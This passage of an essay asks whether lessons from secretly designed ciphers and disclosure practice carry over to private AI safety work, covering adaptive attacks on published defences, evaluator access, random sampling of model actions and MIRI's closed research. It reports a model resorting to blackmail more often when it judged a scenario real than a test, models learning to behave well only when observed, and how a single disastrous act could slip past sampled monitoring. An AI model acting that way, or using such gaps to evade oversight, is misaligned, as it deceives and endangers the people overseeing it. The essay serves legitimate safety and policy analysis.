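| ordinary design mistakes | COMP128, GEA-2, Crypto-1 |
| no serious flaw found so far | Skipjack, TEA2, TEA3 |

Only three of the eleven cases clearly support the claim that closed groups overlook mistakes that outsiders would catch. The first five show instead that secrecy lets designers sell a weak cipher as a strong one. ETSI defends TEA1 by saying that export rules required a weak cipher, which may explain the weakness but doesn't explain why ETSI didn't disclose it.

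Openness did not protect a design from the same pressure either. Declassified documents show that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. In 1979 Inman had called the accusation that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". Because the design was published, Diffie and Hellman could see that the key was short, and they campaigned unsuccessfully against it.

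Published designs also fail often. More than a quarter of the losing entries in NIST's contests have a practical attack, and SIKE was public for 11 years before it was broken. The contest failure rate isn't comparable to the eight failures out of eleven in the table, because the contests record every entry, while nobody knows how many secret ciphers exist. The contests are also meant to eliminate bad designs before anyone uses them, whereas people had already bought most of the secret ones.

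A fair test of whether disclosure helps security would follow similar designs by similar people, some published and some not. Anderson suggested a similar study of a software program that had split into an open and a closed version, but cryptography has no good equivalent. The cases show more about how secrecy fails than about how often it does. In mass-market products, the design eventually becomes known, and until then buyers cannot tell a sound cipher from a deliberately weak one.

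### Coordinated disclosure

People who find flaws must decide how to disclose them before better statistics are available. In the late 1980s and 1990s, many posted the flaws they found to mailing lists such as Bugtraq, a practice called full disclosure. This immediately alerted both users and potential attackers. The usual compromise now is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately warns those who can fix the flaw and publishes after a delay. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, report that security researchers widely accept both steps as best practice but still argue about the timing. Many companies invite reports of flaws, and some pay for them.

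Coordinated disclosure suits cases in which publication would greatly help both attackers and defenders, because it gives defenders a head start. It resembles the NSA's voluntary review, in which authors in the 1980s sent their papers to an agency that benefited when foreign governments' ciphers stayed weak. Under coordinated disclosure, however, the warning goes to someone who can repair the flaw, and the finder normally decides when to publish.

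That deadline matters because Anderson's group found that vendors often kept quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act. One vendor spent a nine-month notice period arguing about which department was to blame. Legal threats can backfire. When Citibank sought a court order in 2003 to stop Anderson and two colleagues from discussing flaws in cash-machine systems, the three published their report just before the hearing, and people downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

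The right delay depends on how long a repair takes. NXP had about seven months' notice of the MIFARE attacks in both 2008 and 2015. Midnight Blue waited about 19 months to publish after warning the Dutch government about TETRA. Even in that time, TEA1 could not be updated, because every radio on a network had to change cipher together. With hardware like this, a delay mostly gives the owners time to plan, and only if someone tells them about the flaw. Telling them all is risky because, as Swire pointed out, a company that tells thousands of service engineers about a flaw can hardly expect to keep it from hackers.

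Delaying disclosure also leaves users trusting a broken system and lets anyone who found the flaw independently keep exploiting it. Hall and colleagues stress that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the paper describing it. They are right, but a paper can still let people carry out an attack they could never have found themselves.

The person choosing the disclosure date is not neutral either. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Stanford Magazine that researchers who have made a breakthrough naturally want people to know. Hellman admitted to a similar motive in his fight with the NSA. He said he had meant to weigh both sides, but then thought, "Forget about what's right. Go with this, you've got a tiger by the tail." He still believed he would have done most of the same things, but he was troubled that he had decided first and found the reasons afterwards. Researchers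 can remove at least some of that temptation by fixing a notice period before they know what they will find.

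## Does the lesson carry over to secret AI safety work?

AI companies do much of their safety work in private. Their staff design safeguards, test new models for dangerous behaviour and decide whether the results are good enough for a release, and everyone else sees only what the company publishes. The poor record of secretly designed ciphers seems to count against this arrangement. But getting from ciphers to AI takes four premises:

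1. Closed teams miss errors that outsiders would find.
2. Outsiders have the skill, the motive and the access to find them.
3. Somebody can fix what they find.
4. Publication does not help adversaries more than it helps defenders.

In NIST's contests, anyone could download a candidate and attack it, rivals had a motive to do so, and designers could withdraw a broken cipher before anyone used it. These conditions hold less well for AI. Whether the lesson carries over also depends on what a company would publish. It could publish a safety method, which is a technique such as a way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests. It could publish test results, which record how a model behaved when somebody probed it. Or it could publish a safety argument, often called a safety case, which sets out why the developer thinks the model is safe enough to use.

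Secrecy about model weights and capability research is a separate question, because a company could keep both secret and still publish a good deal about its safety work. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. Capability research is work on making models more powerful.

### Re-testing published defences

Machine learning also has evidence of the errors that teams miss. Since about 2013, researchers have known that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a program mislabel it. Many groups proposed defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine from papers that a leading conference had accepted that year. The designers of each had claimed it would withstand an attacker who knew exactly how it worked.

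Seven of the nine defences relied on the same effect, which made the standard attacks fail without making the program much harder to fool. Attacks adapted to each defence beat six of the seven completely and the other partly. With those six, the program labelled at most 9 per cent of images correctly under attack. The remaining two defences trained the program on altered images, and it still labelled 47 per cent correctly with one and 15 per cent with the other. Wagner had earlier attacked A5/1 and Carlini later worked on seven-round AES, so some of the same people have tested both ciphers and defences of this kind.

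The designers had published their work and the conference's reviewers had accepted it, so secrecy did not cause these failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defence, and warned that people who have worked hard on a defence easily assume that it works. Random testing is also bad at finding the rare failures that an attacker would deliberately look for. A million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing a flaw that shows up one time in a billion.

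The methods for detecting bad defences also needed checking. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of a defence that only appears to work, and cautioned that the list might miss some cases. Others began to treat the list as a conclusive test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that it cannot be one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) studied language models, the systems behind chatbots. Stronger attacks, adapted to the defences, again got past published protections against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model reads).

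This is good evidence that people overrate defences they built themselves, but weaker evidence that only outsiders can correct them. A company could give a separate internal team full access to a model and more computing power than any university has, and that team might catch most of what Athalye's group caught. Its members would still have to tell their own managers to delay a product, and the errors Kantrowitz called "cherished" are the ones that persist despite such warnings.

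Constant attack also has a drawback. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes a field where reviewers are so used to broken defences that they want new ones to be almost perfect, which discourages people from working on defences. Reviewers have been less strict with papers that propose attacks.

### Hall, Mundahl and Park's parallels

A reviewer can refute a claim only if it is stated precisely. Hall and colleagues, who compared AI with computer security, therefore recommend threat models, which specify what a system protects, against whom and under what conditions. They think AI researchers have become better at stating what a system guarantees but pay less attention to what it does not. An honest threat model for TEA1, for example, would have had to mention the 32-bit key. Ideally, anyone who thought of a new danger could check whether the developer claimed to have dealt with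 it.

They also want AI companies to invite many reviewers, as NIST does, and to agree on a procedure for reporting flaws. The terms of service of many AI products forbid or discourage the necessary tests, and some researchers have had to remove findings from their work. Hall and colleagues compare this to the early days of computer security, when companies often threatened people who reported flaws.

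The last parallel Hall and colleagues draw concerns public trust. Most people cannot judge encryption or AI, and they often cannot avoid them, for instance when a welfare office uses an algorithm. They have to rely on experts having checked the system, as they rely on the certification of bridges. Customers rarely demand openness, so companies have little commercial reason to provide it, and Hall and colleagues think regulation may be necessary.

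These recommendations are especially sensible for safety arguments, because a reader can notice a missing step without special access. But inviting scrutiny does not guarantee that anyone competent will provide it. For example, the flaw in the cipher SpoC was overlooked for a long time.

### Who can examine a model

Some outsiders have the motive to scrutinize this work. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic published a 319-page system card, its report on tests and safeguards, for the models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The next day, Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) drew attention to a passage that another reader had picked out, which said that Anthropic had limited how well the model would help with requests about developing advanced language models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* objected that this happened silently, and argued that companies should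 take guarantees about how a model behaves in use as seriously as the goals they train it towards.

The critics could object within a day because Anthropic had disclosed the measure. GSM's customers had no such chance to object to their shortened keys. But companies also have an incentive not to disclose such measures, because critics then have less to object to.

Access is a bigger problem because testing a safeguard usually requires the model it protects, whereas anyone with a computer can attack a published cipher. *Model access for third parties*, an essay from mid-2026, warned of a growing gap between the models company staff can use and those available to outside safety researchers. The public could not then buy access to the most powerful models at any price, and the essay's author knew of almost no outside safety groups that had it. Staff may also have a model for months before its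 release.

The usual compromise is to invite a few reviewers. According to the discussion under the essay, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before release. Apollo Research, another evaluator, did not have a version of Claude Fable without its strict filters on AI research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to give evaluation teams suitable access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

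METR also published a review of OpenAI in October 2026. Arrangements like these let outsiders look for faults without the company publishing everything. The public still has to trust a small group that depends on the company for access, as it did with the five reviewers of Skipjack. One METR employee wrote in the same discussion that the group would at some point be able to complain publicly about missing access, usually in its report on the model, but did not remember the exact policy on what staff may disclose about their access. An evaluator could settle that doubt by publishing the terms of its access, including what its staff may disclose.

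### Flaws without a repair

Cryptographers can usually replace a broken design with a sound one, and HAWK's designers could withdraw theirs, but an AI developer may have no sound alternative. In the 2018 re-test of image classifiers, two of the defences trained the classifier on altered images. Even with the better of these, the classifier mislabelled more than half of the images under attack.

Hall and colleagues mention the AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity might be a better comparison than computer security, because flaws there are also hard to fix. A software company can release an update when somebody publishes a weakness, but nobody can do that for the human immune system, so biologists have more reason to hesitate before publishing.

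People can still act on a flaw they cannot repair. Hall and colleagues tell the history of anonymised data, which companies and public bodies once published freely after removing names. From the late 1990s, researchers showed they could identify people in such data, including records of films Netflix customers had watched. No one found a perfect method of anonymisation, but organisations became more careful about what they released, and researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person.

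The same could happen with a failed AI safeguard. A company that learns of the failure can delay a release, restrict who uses the model or stop relying on the safeguard in its safety argument. These steps don't help once the model's weights are public, just as nobody could recall the Netflix data after its release.

### What publication gives away

Anderson's symmetry result, that secrecy can slow attackers and testers equally, is of limited use here because it depends on both looking for the same flaws. Published safety work might also help rival developers build stronger models or help a model evade its own tests.

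| What a company might publish | What outsiders could check | How it might help an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| safety methods | whether they withstand adapted attacks | shows what to get around, and may contain ideas for stronger models |
| test results | whether the tests measure the right thing and give the same result again | points to weaknesses that are still open |
| safety arguments | whether the conclusion follows and what it leaves out | shows which dangers the company is not watching for |

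Hall and colleagues concede several differences from computer security. A cipher works the same way whatever messages people put into it, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data. Reviewers may need that data to understand the model, while privacy law or other people's rights may prevent its release. Also, once people know which performance score decides an outcome, they work to raise it, and it stops measuring what it was meant to measure. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in security, where publishing a design should not make it less useful.

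They are less convincing on misuse. They note that security researchers have long defended encrypted messaging, which criminals use too, because it also protects dissidents and journalists. But a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards has fewer innocent users. They accept that the right answer depends on context, and that fears of human extinction have no parallel in the security debate.

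Companies train AI models on much of the public internet, including papers on how earlier models misbehaved and how researchers caught them. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* calls this material an "adversarial manual" from which later models could learn to behave well only when observed. The essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of cases when it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it concluded that the scenario was a test.

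Those figures are a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests, but they do not show that the model learned the difference from published research. Companies could also try to keep such papers out of their training data, though each can do so only for its own models. The essay itself accepts that making AI safer requires researchers to document and share failures.

### Looking for a replaceable key

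Kerckhoffs dealt with this kind of problem by putting the secrecy into something easy to change. Carlini and colleagues apply his principle to machine learning. They say any secret a defender keeps must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. A fresh random choice for each input can meet this requirement, but adding the same secret number to every output does not, because an attacker can find the number by subtracting the expected output from the real one.

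Some researchers have built literal keys into their defences. The defence in *The Taboo Trap* (2018) looks for suspicious activity inside an image classifier, and the key selects which checks it makes. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each image before the classifier sees it. Replacing that key means retraining the classifier, which is tolerable for a small model but very expensive for a large language model.

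The weights of a large model are secret, but they make a poor key. A company cannot change them cheaply or recall a stolen copy, so they are more like the French army's codebook.

Test questions are a better candidate. A company can publish its testing method, keep the questions private and write new ones if they leak. But good questions take skilled work to write, and a model could recognise a test from its general style without having seen the exact questions.

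The closest equivalent is probably the random choice of what to inspect. In rock-paper-scissors, a player must hide the next move but can safely announce that every move will be random. A company could likewise announce that people will examine a random 5 per cent of a model's actions. If the model misbehaves 50 times, the chance that at least one case lands in the sample is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent, even if the model knows the rule. This works only if the inspectors recognise misbehaviour. It also offers little protection against a single disastrous act, which has a 95 per cent chance of not being examined.

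Many safeguards have no such part to keep secret. *A perspective on AI safety*, a short research note, recommends a different lesson from cryptography, which is to state the assumptions behind a defence, derive what it guarantees if they are true, and then try to break them. A failure then shows whether the method or an assumption was wrong. However, the mathematical tools for this are hard to scale up to modern models, according to the note.

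### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, tried secrecy for theoretical safety research. Its director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them.

Soares mainly worried that a better theory of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought it would be harmless to publish a safety idea like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors in a calculation but does not speed it up. But a safety idea might instead be like probability theory, which does not recognise pictures of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of programs that do. Soares thought MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of idea it would find.

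He also reported that researchers thought more freely in closed meetings because they did not have to judge first whether an idea was dangerous. He doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas, since even people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood its aims. He expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from other scientists and more trouble recruiting staff and raising money, but he still thought the policy would speed up the research.

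Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the undisclosed project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI (2024) later shifted its focus to informing policymakers and the public.

Ambitious theoretical projects often fail, and few outsiders had the skill or interest to help with this one, so it would be unfair to blame the secrecy for the failure. But the secrecy left nobody outside to help Soares decide among his three explanations. The announcement also described the approach only in outline, so other researchers could spend years on the same failed approach, as academics did with the idea behind GCHQ's Soliloquy.

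Donors had trouble judging the work too. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader asked for a list of projects and their costs, and at least a general description of any too dangerous to explain. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not why the lists were missing, and that donors who wanted a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

MIRI's argument was strongest for early theory that nobody was using. It is much weaker for a company that has already put a safeguard into a product, where users bear the risk if the safeguard fails.

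### Kokotajlo's middle course

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's 2025 *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expected a company that built one to hide it for months while using it to develop more powerful systems. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for determining whether it could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

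He most feared a fault that would lead the system to stop people from noticing and fixing that fault. If the system is more capable than its makers, even one such fault could be catastrophic. He also thought that even a well-intentioned small group with sole control of AGI would be tempted to use it to seize power.

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would start a reckless race. He changed his mind after concluding that the race was happening anyway and that rival governments would find out through spying. He noted that the Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project even while it was hidden from Congress.

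He did not propose releasing the weights. Under his plan, a company would instead:

- publish its best internal scores once its models passed an agreed level
- give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally
- publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments
- let its own employees criticise the safety case in public without prior approval.

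Kokotajlo estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety case and the search for faults. That seems optimistic, because skilled reviewers are scarce and ten thousand account holders would not all be experts. But even a few hundred good reviewers would be much better than a few dozen insiders. They could also try to repeat the company's tests, which readers of a published report cannot do.

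He admitted that the plan would let some bad actors learn things sooner and that the same small group would still make the decisions, and he was unsure of the details. If he is wrong about the race, the published scores are probably the riskiest part, because rivals would learn from them what is possible. Rivals would learn much less from the safety case, but outsiders could hardly judge it without knowing what the model can do.
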